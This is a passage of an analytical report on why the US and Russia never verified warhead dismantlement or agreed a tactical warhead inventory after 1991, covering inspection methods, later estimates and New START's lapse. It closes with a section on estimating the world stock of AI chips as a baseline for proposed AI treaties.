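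Inspectors could also control the gates of a fenced-off part of the plant and check everything that goes in or out, a method called portal monitoring. It suits missiles, which need a heavy lorry or railway wagon to move. But someone could smuggle the nuclear parts of a warhead over a fence, so inspectors would need to watch the whole perimeter continuously. They would also have to search the area thoroughly at the start, in case the owner had hidden parts there.

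At the store for nuclear material, the inspector must confirm that the containers are the ones that left the dismantlement room and that nobody removes their contents. Seals and cameras help with both. The experts also saw some value in watching the plant burn the explosives and destroy the electronics, since this would make it harder for the owner to rebuild the warhead.

They combined these measures into four packages and rated each one. The ratings depend on whether the two countries agree to exchange secret design information, because inspectors could measure more if they did. Where the table gives two ratings for acceptability to Russia, the first applies if no secret data is exchanged.

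| Package | Confidence without secret data | Confidence with secret data | Acceptability to Russia | Cost of preparation and first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the stores and the route to the plant | Low | Moderate | High; low to moderate | $2.5 million |
| Add portal monitoring | Moderate | High | Low | $12 million |
| Add searches and chain of custody inside the plant, without portal monitoring | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate; low to moderate | $6.5 million |
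| Add observation of the dismantling itself | Moderate | High | Low | $6.5 million |

Only two of the packages could give high confidence. Both required an exchange of secrets, and the experts expected Russia to reject them.

### Measuring a secret object

In 1967 the US government tested inspection on its own weapons in an exercise called Field Test FT-34. The inspectors, nearly all serving military officers, examined 40 real nuclear weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, and had to tell them apart. The organisers gave them four levels of access and counted the pieces of secret information exposed at each level over the whole exercise.

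| What inspectors could examine | Correct answers | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon, its size and weight | 48% | 34 |
| Also the inside, through open hatches, with Geiger counters | 68% | 41 |
| Also neutron and gamma-ray measurements, and photographs | 75% | 60 |
| Also X-ray plates | 80% | 112 |

Inspectors who saw only the outside did worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by calling every object real. The X-ray plates exposed 52 more secrets and raised the average score by five points. Even this gain is doubtful, because the four-man teams scored 78 per cent with the plates and 89 per cent without them.

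Later researchers looked for ways to measure a warhead without showing the inspector the results. An attribute test checks whether an object has a few agreed properties. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA negotiators settled on three for plutonium. It must be present, contain no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as weapons material does, and have a mass above an agreed minimum. A template test compares the object's radiation with that recorded from a warhead of the same type.

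A specialist could work out parts of the design from the raw data of either test. To prevent this, the negotiators' experts developed an information barrier, which Shea (2001) describes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*. A gamma-ray detector identifies the plutonium and its isotopes, and a neutron counter helps measure how much there is. The instruments work inside an enclosure that blocks signals in both directions. A computer compares the measurements with the agreed values and shows the inspector only whether the object passed or failed. If anyone opens the enclosure, a security system disables the equipment.

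An object can pass an attribute test without being a warhead. A spare plutonium component, or a lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass, would meet all three conditions. The test also does not show how much plutonium an object contains beyond the minimum. If, hypothetically, the minimum were two kilograms and a component contained four, someone could remove almost half the plutonium before the measurement and the component would still pass. A real weapon that used only uranium would fail.

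A template comparison is harder to cheat, but only if the template was recorded from a genuine warhead. If the owner supplied a fake for the recording, every identical fake would match it.

Inspectors also have to trust the equipment. According to Shea, the host country would manufacture it and certify that it leaked no secrets, so the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had rigged it. He called this the agency's most challenging task. The negotiators thought the most workable solution was for the host to build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and keep the others under seal.

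FT-34 had shown how easily a host could cheat. While inspectors were analysing uranium and plutonium from the weapons, the organisers secretly altered samples or instruments 187 times. The inspectors caught seven of these alterations, mostly because equipment had failed or laboratory staff had made mistakes. Three professional scientists from one of the plants faced twelve and caught none.

### What a perfect count of dismantlements would leave open

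Even if inspectors had overcome all these problems and watched Russia dismantle exactly 10,000 warheads between 1992 and 1997, they would have known the rate of dismantlement but not how many warheads remained. The CIA estimated that there were between 25,000 and 35,000 at the start. That would have left between 15,000 and 25,000, still a range of 10,000, plus any that the plants had built in the meantime.

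A committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, proposed that the two countries first declare all their warheads and nuclear material, cooperate to confirm the declarations, and then subtract what inspectors saw them dismantle from the declared totals. Inspectors would also need to monitor the production of new warheads.

Errors in the initial total matter more as an arsenal shrinks. Cliff and colleagues recall that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, made this argument in 1961. Four hundred hidden warheads would be little more than 1 per cent of an arsenal of 30,000, but 40 per cent of a declared arsenal of 1,000.

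### Proposals from 1992 to 1997

Russia at first ruled out any direct American involvement in dismantling warheads, according to *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Yevgeny Primakov, director of the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, gave his reasons for resisting a count in a memo to Yegor Gaidar, first deputy head of the government, on 16 March 1992. He was responding to plans for a group to coordinate the elimination of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's summary lists Yeltsin as the recipient, but the memo is addressed to Gaidar.

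Primakov advised Russia's negotiators to concentrate on the control and protection of nuclear materials, and doubted that they should emphasise accounting for warheads and materials. He wrote that his service had information that the Americans still wanted a full "inventory" of the arsenal, with the goal of "subsequently placing them under American control".

He was open to foreign help and suggested involving Britain, which was offering equipment to transport warheads, and France, partly to push Washington towards agreements that would benefit both sides. He offered no evidence that the Americans wanted control of the weapons. The memo does not show what Gaidar decided, but Russia often acted consistently with this advice later, accepting money to move and store nuclear material while resisting requests to count or trace it.

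Primakov was right that some Americans wanted an inventory. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* cites a condition on monitoring warheads that the US Senate attached when it approved START I on 1 October 1992. The condition required the president to seek, in any further treaty on strategic arms, a reciprocal arrangement for monitoring the number of nuclear weapons on each side, including inspections and exchanges of data. This arrangement would not have given Washington control of any Russian weapon. The condition did not bind Moscow, however, and START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed three months later, included no such arrangement.

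Clinton and Yeltsin took up the idea in January 1994. At that summit and later ones, they agreed to exchange data on their stocks of warheads and nuclear material, and to let each other's inspectors confirm declarations of surplus material. Officials called the subject of these talks "safeguards, transparency and irreversibility". "Irreversibility" meant that neither side could put the material back into weapons. The two governments needed a legal agreement on protecting secret warhead data before they could exchange it. The talks stalled in late 1995, before the governments had concluded that agreement or exchanged the data. An exchange would have required Russia to state the totals that Primakov had wanted to keep out of the negotiations.

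At Helsinki on 21 March 1997, the two presidents agreed that a future START III treaty should include transparency measures for strategic warhead inventories and for the destruction of strategic warheads. This went beyond the earlier START treaties. But they agreed only to explore separate measures for tactical warheads, about which outsiders knew least. Negotiations on START III were to begin once START II entered into force, which it never did.

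In November 1998 Russian and American specialists met in Washington to discuss how to make progress. According to the summary in the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Workshop on Warhead Transparency*, a core group that included Bukharin and Luongo still saw major policy issues that the governments had to resolve before any meaningful transparency in dismantlement was possible.

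### The dispute over the Mayak store

Washington had more leverage at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, because it was paying for a facility there to store material from dismantled warheads. After 1991, Russian officials said a shortage of secure storage might slow dismantlement. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help design the facility and later planned to pay half the cost of building it. By 1999 Russia had run short of money, and the Pentagon expected to pay about 90 per cent of the cost, or $413 million, for a building half the planned size, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999).

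The Americans wanted to confirm that the plutonium in the store came only from dismantled warheads. The Soviet Union had produced much more nuclear material than its arsenal contained. GAO estimated that the Soviets may have made enough for over 70,000 weapons, more than twice as many as they had. Russia could therefore have put plutonium from other stocks into the store and left warheads intact in their bunkers.

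By April 1999 negotiators had drafted an agreement that could have assured the United States that the plutonium was secure and would not return to weapons. But the Russians had not accepted American proposals for confirming where the plutonium came from. Cliff and colleagues report that the Russians also wanted to melt plutonium components into two-kilogram balls before inspection. A ball could pass a test for weapons-grade plutonium but would no longer be shaped like a weapon part, so inspectors would have had to follow the material from an earlier stage to know its origin.

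The Pentagon offered to help prepare, pack and transport the plutonium, at an estimated cost of up to $650 million, if Russia gave Americans access to the plants that did the preparation and packing. Congress had also barred the Pentagon from spending the 1998 funds on Mayak until the Pentagon reported an agreement that included the principle of transparency. But Washington wanted the plutonium in a secure store wherever it came from, which probably made the threat to withhold money less credible. GAO (2003) still found that Russian ministries often denied American officials access to key nuclear sites.

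### The Trilateral Initiative

The three-way negotiations that produced the plutonium tests had begun in September 1996 as the Trilateral Initiative. The plan was for the United States and Russia to place surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA inspection. Both countries' existing inspection agreements with the IAEA let them choose what to submit and, in principle, withdraw it later.

Negotiators considered four levels of verification. The IAEA could accept only material with no secret properties left. It could accept material in secret forms, including whole plutonium components, without proving that it came from warheads. It could check that components were characteristic of warheads. Or it could start verification where crews separated warheads from their missiles. The negotiators chose to accept secret forms without proof of origin, because converting the material to remove its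 secret properties would take too long and they thought the more demanding checks posed too great a risk to secrecy. Even if the initiative had succeeded, it would not have shown that Russia had dismantled any particular warhead.

Within those limits, the experts built and demonstrated a prototype information barrier and identified Mayak and a uranium plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, as possible inspection sites. The three parties negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). After nearly 200 meetings, the working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification.

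The initiative ended in 2002 without any routine inspections. Cliff and colleagues give several reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole components, while Russia preferred to submit plutonium melted into balls. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for authority to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. The two countries also agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium each, which drew political attention away from the initiative.

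The parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment or what to do if an object failed the test. New governments in Washington and Moscow decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it.

### Why the governments did not agree

Both governments had good reason to protect warhead designs, as FT-34 had shown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also barred them from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, which limited what they could show the IAEA's international staff. But secrecy about designs cannot fully explain why Russia withheld its totals, because an official could say how many nuclear artillery shells Russia had without revealing how they worked.

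Moscow had also been willing to risk revealing secrets when it wanted an agreement. In July 1989 it let American scientists place a gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a live warhead on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. They measured for about 20 minutes and kept the full results, which showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Most analysts agree that this single measurement did not reveal sensitive design details. A Soviet team in helicopters detected the warhead's neutrons from 30 and 80 metres away but could not tell what type of warhead it was.

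The Soviet government was trying to show that a treaty could limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, where the United States was ahead, but Washington maintained that nobody could verify such limits adequately. According to the leader of the American team, the US government discouraged the scientists from going because it did not want to set a precedent for a return visit to an American warship. The US Navy also objected to measures that would reveal which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Washington was therefore resisting warhead inspections only three years before the Senate asked for them.

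Another obstacle was that the two countries were dismantling warheads at different rates. Handler thought Russia might reject an arrangement that let Americans verify the destruction of thousands of Russian warheads while Russians saw only hundreds of American ones destroyed. This explains the late 1990s better than the first years after 1991, when the United States was dismantling about 1,400 to 1,900 warheads a year and Russia would have had plenty to inspect in return.

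The cost of inspections in the United States does little to explain why verified dismantlement was not agreed. Preparing Pantex for portal monitoring would have cost $12 million, and a permanent team of inspectors another $5.5 million a year, compared with $413 million for the Mayak store. Cost would have been a more serious problem for Russia, which had at least four dismantlement plants and much less money. But the United States was already paying for much of the work on Russia's nuclear material and could have offered to pay for inspections too.

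Primakov's memo is direct evidence of suspicion, and Russia's refusals at Mayak are consistent with it. Not all Russians shared his view. In *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, Russian specialists called the lack of dismantlement verification a serious drawback of the START agreements and argued that the next treaty should include such verification.

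Timing probably mattered as much as any of these objections. In the autumn of 1991, Washington wanted the tactical warheads moved quickly, and Bush did not ask for inspections as part of his initiative. By the time American officials were seriously pursuing warhead data in 1994, Russia had held all the tactical warheads for almost two years. Washington then had to ask for access to weapons that were already where it wanted them, and offer in return inspections of American plants that US officials were reluctant to open. Suspicion in Moscow made refusal more likely, but the United States had also missed its best opportunity to secure inspections.

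### Later tests on real warheads and stand-ins

Researchers have since kept working on the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Between 2000 and 2003, British government scientists measured the radiation from three of their country's warhead types, including the Trident warhead then in service. They could detect the nuclear material from outside, though often only within a few metres, and could tell how many warheads a container held. They warned that someone might reconstruct parts of the design from the raw data. Only British staff with security clearance took part, so the work did not show that a foreign inspector could safely do the same.

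Britain and Norway, which began working together in 2007, avoided the problem by using an invented weapon and a site with artificial secrets. They practised inspection procedures and developed an information barrier. Cliff and colleagues, whose organisation observed the project, found nothing to suggest that verified dismantlement was technically impossible. Specialists kept developing the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Its designers had to calibrate it with unclassified material that could be quite unlike the secret objects it was meant to test.

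A newer method tries to avoid recording the secret at all. In 2014 the American researchers Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a "zero-knowledge" test, which lets an inspector learn that two objects match without learning anything else about them. The inspector sends neutrons through an object towards a row of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring all of them to the same total. If the warhead would add 600 counts at one detector and 200 at another, and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner starts them at 400 and 800. A different object produces uneven totals.

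The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on a reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set prepared for a fake has an even chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it would show an uneven pattern. Repeating the test makes cheating riskier, but inspectors still need a reference warhead they know is genuine.

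In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the principle on small cubes of aluminium and steel. Two years later Jayson Vavrek and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried a related gamma-ray method on warhead stand-ins that included depleted uranium.

Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) records that the United States and Russia suspended on-site inspections of each other's deployed strategic forces under New START on 1 April 2020. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation has since run a workshop on negotiating inspections, described in its *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). In a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads, participants considered how negotiators could balance confidence in the results against the intrusiveness of the inspections.

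## What the missing inventory meant afterwards

Because Moscow never declared its warheads, no foreign government could later establish whether any had gone missing, and no one could measure how far Russia had kept its promises to cut its tactical warheads. Both questions were still unanswered in 2026.

### Claims of lost warheads

The best-known figure for possible losses is the 250 warheads that Dick Cheney mentioned in December 1991. He assumed 99 per cent control for the sake of argument, so the figure was not an estimate. The National Security Archive nevertheless describes it as a prediction that 250 or more warheads would leak. It says that none did, and gives much of the credit to the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Even if no warhead leaked, it does not follow that the programme prevented 250 losses.

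The most specific report of a loss came from the Russian Far East. In late May 1992 the news agency Postfactum reported a search for 23 nuclear warheads, missing since March from Komsomolsk-on-Amur, a city with a submarine shipyard. Vladimir Desyatov, the Russian president's envoy in the region, had made the loss public and was said to be looking for the warheads himself. JPRS reprinted the replies. The head of the Far Eastern Military District said his district had nothing to do with the warheads, and one of its artillery generals said he had never heard of the loss. Unnamed sources told Postfactum that the warheads belonged to the navy, were probably meant for unfinished submarines, and should not have been in the city. On 3 June the defence ministry said it had no record of any lost nuclear weapon.

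These replies can be reconciled. The district's officers were answering for the army, and in 1992 each service still kept its own accounts. The navy may have assigned the warheads on paper to submarines that were not ready for them and stored the warheads elsewhere. Desyatov may also have been mistaken, since specialists doubted his knowledge of nuclear weapons. The ministry said it registered every weapon individually, so it could have shown an outsider the entries for these 23, but no outsider had an earlier list to compare them with.

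In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general and former secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed that Russia could not account for dozens of portable nuclear devices, popularly known as suitcase bombs. The number he gave varied, and Russian officials denied that any weapons were missing. Lebed's former post made the claim hard to ignore, but neither he nor his critics produced serial numbers or depot records to support their positions.

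The main evidence that nothing leaked is that no stolen warhead has turned up. How much this proves depends on how many warheads might have been lost. Suppose, for illustration, that each lost warhead had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered through a sale, a police seizure or an explosion. If each were discovered or stayed hidden independently of the others, the chance that *n* lost warheads would all stay hidden is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about three in a million for 250 warheads, 31 per cent for 23, and 95 per cent for one. But 23 warheads stolen together might well stay hidden together. The lack of any discovery is therefore strong evidence against hundreds of scattered losses but weak evidence against a single theft.

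Conditions inside Russia gave some reason for concern. Documents published by the Archive show that the two main weapons laboratories had not paid their staff for July 1993. In 1994 the US embassy reported "holes in the fence" at nuclear facilities. These gaps existed because Soviet security had relied more on secret police controls and isolation than on protecting each site. The reports mostly concern laboratories and nuclear material, and the material was easier to steal than a warhead in a guarded bunker. In September 1991 American intelligence had judged the protection of strategic weapons generally adequate, barring a major crisis such as a countrywide civil war.

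The absence of any sign of a stolen warhead in later years adds less evidence that none was stolen than the same absence in earlier years. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian missile specialist, wrote in 1994 that Soviet warheads had a permitted life of 12 years. A warhead that was new when stolen in 1991 would have passed that limit by 2003, and a thief would have struggled to maintain it, though its plutonium or uranium would still have been usable.

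In the middle of that decade, some members of Congress tried to fund the missing inventory. Their bill, described in *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (Woolf, 2010), would have authorised $5 million to help Russia complete a count of its tactical weapons, but Congress did not consider it in detail. The sum was about 1 per cent of what the Pentagon had expected to spend on the Mayak store, but money would not have overcome Russia's reluctance to share the count.

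### Present estimates of the tactical stock

In 2010 experts' estimates of Russia's tactical warheads ranged from 2,000 to 6,000, according to Woolf. The range has since narrowed. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, put the number at "up to 2,000". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate 1,794 in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. They separately estimate that about 1,020 retired warheads of all kinds await dismantlement.

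They study satellite photographs of bases, official statements and press reports, and judge how many launchers of each type have a nuclear role, since nearly all can also fire conventional weapons. But they also adjusted their estimate to fit Correll's statement that there were about 4,600 warheads in all, 2,600 of them strategic. Their strategic estimate already matched his, so they raised the tactical one to bring the total closer to his.

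The previous year's estimate had been just under 1,480, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The estimate rose by more than 300 in a year, largely because the US government had published a number. In 2023 it had been 1,816 (Kristensen, Korda and Johns 2023, *Nuclear Notebook*).

Kristensen and colleagues say they do not have high confidence in the tactical figure. They also warn that official and private reports can keep citing each other until a number looks better supported than it is. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), is not an independent check, because Kristensen and Korda also work on the other estimate.

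In *Atomic Accounting*, Sutyagin (2012) tried to avoid this dependence on earlier numbers. Sutyagin, a former Soviet air-defence officer, argued that the Russian military assigns tactical warheads to units, such as air regiments, missile brigades and ships, according to the tasks each must perform. If the standard for an air regiment were 12 warheads, for example, ten regiments would have 120, however many aircraft each flew. He worked out a standard for each type of unit and multiplied it by the number of units. The table compares his results with the 2012 estimate by Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, which he reproduces, and with the 2026 estimate.

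| Warheads for | Sutyagin, 2012 | Kristensen and Norris, 2012 | Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 128–210 | about 170 | 232 |
| Navy | 330 | about 700 | 767 |
| Air force | 334 | about 730 | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | 68–166 | 300–400 | 307 |
| Total | 860–1,040 | about 2,000 | 1,794 |

Most of the disagreement in 2012 was over the navy and the air force, where Sutyagin counted fewer than half as many warheads as the other two estimates. He included only those that units could use at short notice, and thought Russia held about 900 more in reserve. With the reserve included, his total of about 1,900 is close to the other two, but they did not use the reserve category in the same way.

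Sutyagin tested his method on earlier years. It gave about 13,000 tactical warheads for 1991 and 3,300 for 2005, a fall of 75 per cent, which is what Russian officials had claimed. This supports his account of which units lost their nuclear role, but not his figures for warheads per unit. If those figures were all twice too high, the correct totals would be 6,500 and 1,650, and the fall would still be 75 per cent.

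His criticism of other estimates is more persuasive. He says that SIPRI got its 2011 estimate of 3,700 to 5,400 by applying the official 75 per cent cut to estimates from the 1990s. Dividing SIPRI's figures by 0.25 gives 14,800 and 21,600, almost exactly the 1991 totals of Norris and Arkin (15,000) and Arbatov (21,700). If SIPRI used those totals, a number that a newspaper may have calculated from a minister's remark was still influencing estimates twenty years later.

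### Whether Russia kept its 1991–1992 pledges

In 2020 the US government assessed that Russia was not adhering to all of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. It accepted that Russia had moved its tactical warheads into fewer storage sites and had probably cut the stockpile as it claimed. But Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy every warhead for the ground forces, and American officials believed that Russia had kept warheads for the SS-21, a Soviet short-range missile, and had others for its replacement, the Iskander.

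The charges that Russia had not kept all of its pledges relied partly on Russian statements. In 2003 the head of the army's missile and artillery troops said that his men still trained to use tactical nuclear weapons. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all of its pledges. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry responded to similar charges by saying that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent and moved the rest to central stores. This did not answer the charge, because Russia could have done both and still kept some of the warheads it had promised to destroy.

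By 2022 the State Department had found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding. American analysts may have learned something new, or the department may have applied a different standard to promises that were never legally binding. Kristensen and colleagues still attribute 232 warheads to ground-based missiles. Even if Russia destroyed all the Soviet warheads of this type and these are new, making them would conflict with Yeltsin's statement that production had ended.

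The American complaint concerned only the promise to destroy all warheads for ground-based missiles. Outsiders could test that promise without knowing the original stock, because a single surviving warhead would break it. Washington could not test the promised partial cuts in naval and anti-aircraft warheads this way.

### Warhead data after New START

Until 2023 the United States and Russia still exchanged some numbers under New START. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the treaty provided for inspections, regular data exchanges and notifications about each side's forces. The last Russian data, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed strategic warheads on 540 launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* reports that the two countries now have no arms control treaty, no informal understanding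 and no negotiations. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war survive, but they don't limit arsenals. The two governments therefore appear to exchange no data on how many warheads they hold.

The loss of the treaty data made small changes harder to detect. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in the previous year, but said Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. New START never covered tactical warheads, but its lapse also affects estimates of them. If analysts estimate the tactical stock by subtracting strategic warheads from a total, any new uncertainty about the strategic number makes the tactical estimate less certain.

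Proposals since then deal mainly with limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a report of last-minute talks on continuing to observe them, though it was unclear whether verification would be included. Washington rejected the offer. RFE/RL reported that on 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". The United States wants China to take part. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in October that future talks could not ignore British and French weapons. It also reports that France, which used to publish the size of its arsenal, announced in March that it would stop.

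Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A count of tactical warheads looks even further off. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia has rejected US efforts to negotiate limits on these weapons, which it regards as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces.

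### Whether verification would have delayed the withdrawals

Defenders of the 1991 approach can argue that demanding declarations would have left warheads scattered across a collapsing state while diplomats disputed lists. Critics can reply that Washington and Kyiv could have asked for much less, such as serial numbers and witnesses at the depots, with almost no delay. The dates of the tactical withdrawal help test both claims.

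| Period | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's announcement to the last train from Ukraine | 27 September 1991 – 6 May 1992 | 222 |
| Ukraine's announcement of its halt to the monitoring agreement | 12 March – 16 April 1992 | 35 |
| Monitoring agreement to the last train | 16 April – 6 May 1992 | 20 |
| Last train to the Alma-Ata deadline | 6 May – 1 July 1992 | 56 |

The dates support the defender on full declarations. The talks on warhead data that began in 1994 stalled after nearly two years, about three times as long as the time from Bush's speech to the last train. Negotiators who began in September 1991 would also have seen the Soviet Union dissolve within three months. Checking the declarations would have taken still more time. Inspectors needed several months to examine South Africa's records, which covered only a handful of weapons.

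The danger of a delay is less certain. Strategic warheads stayed in Ukraine until 1996, and none is known to have gone missing. But most of them sat on missiles in silos, while tactical weapons such as artillery shells and mines were smaller and lay in many more depots. A slow withdrawal could therefore be safe for strategic warheads, but it might not have been as safe for tactical ones.

Witnessed loading, by contrast, was tried. Ukrainian officers watched it after 16 April, and the withdrawal still finished well ahead of the deadline. If shipments had stopped until the agreement, as Kyiv said, about half of Ukraine's tactical warheads left in the 20 days that followed. If Reiss is right that trains resumed in late March, the pace was slower, but there is still no sign that the observers delayed them. Kravchuk's stated reason for halting shipments was the lack of monitoring, so having observers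 in January might have saved time.

Nobody tried to compile a list of serial numbers from the custodians' records. At two minutes per entry, one clerk could have copied the details of 2,500 warheads in about 83 hours. Collecting the records from several services would have taken longer, but the work could have continued while crews prepared the trains.

Secrecy was a more serious obstacle than time. If the factories numbered warheads in sequence, even a partial list of serial numbers could have helped a foreign analyst estimate how many they had made, as Allied statisticians did with German tanks in the Second World War. Primakov, who already suspected the Americans of wanting an inventory, would have had a good argument for refusing. Ukrainian officers could have avoided the problem by attaching their own numbered seals to the containers and asking to see the seals again in Russia.

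Moscow might have rejected that too, since it would have had to let Ukrainians into its storage sites. But it accepted observers at the depots within five weeks of Kravchuk's announcement, when he was threatening to keep the warheads. In the autumn of 1991 Washington had no such control over the weapons, though Congress was about to provide $400 million to help secure and dismantle them.

Seals and lists would have shown whether the warheads from Ukraine had arrived, and given inspectors a starting point if Russia later let them into the dismantlement plants. They would not have shown how many tactical warheads Russia had in total, since most of the Soviet arsenal was already there.

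## How many AI chips exist, and where

Several proposed agreements to limit AI development would begin with an inventory of AI chips, comparable to the warhead inventory that Moscow never provided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains one such draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and would monitor training runs above 10^22.

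The coalition would enforce these limits by controlling AI chips, since training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover small companies as well as the largest data centres. The coalition would have to find the existing chips before it could consolidate them. MIRI's researchers expect intelligence agencies and police to find them using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers.

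*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only MIRI's draft requires gathering the chips together, but seven of the eight include a registry of where chips are, so an agreement may need an inventory even if it leaves every chip where it is. One of the seven, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, also proposes inspecting chip factories and tracking their output. Another, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of checks that use devices on the chips, equipment outside them, and the people who work with them.

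*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which owners would tell a central regulator which chips they had and where, and update the entry after every sale. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set this up in less than a year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes giving each chip a unique identifier. Under this proposal, data-centre chips could be only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them, and inspectors would check that undeclared sites did not hold many.

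Such a registry would be a baseline declaration, and inspectors would need an independent figure for the total to check that it was complete.

### Estimates of the world stock

Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so the best public figures are estimates. Most come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. For Nvidia, the largest maker, Epoch AI divides the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models using remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

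Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of Google's own chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and relies on outside analysts for chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Most of its 90 per cent ranges extend above and below the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

The table shows who owned the chips, using the totals that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. They present the totals as numbers of chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's estimates in H100-equivalents for about the end of 2025.

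| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies identified by name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others, including smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | – |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Almost 4 million of these came from chips it designed itself, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million for that figure.

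The total is growing so fast that any count soon goes out of date. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5 per cent of the main makers' output, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so the main makers together shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continued, makers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the stock to about 42 million.

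Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. The figures for China are especially uncertain. US Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted the largest groups of AI chips, warned that the Chinese data covered only verified systems and should be read as a minimum.

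A chip, its owner and its user may be in three different countries. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, particularly in South-East Asia, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Estimates of computing power by user are imprecise, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the amount used by Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need the location of each chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track.

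### Checking the total against other records

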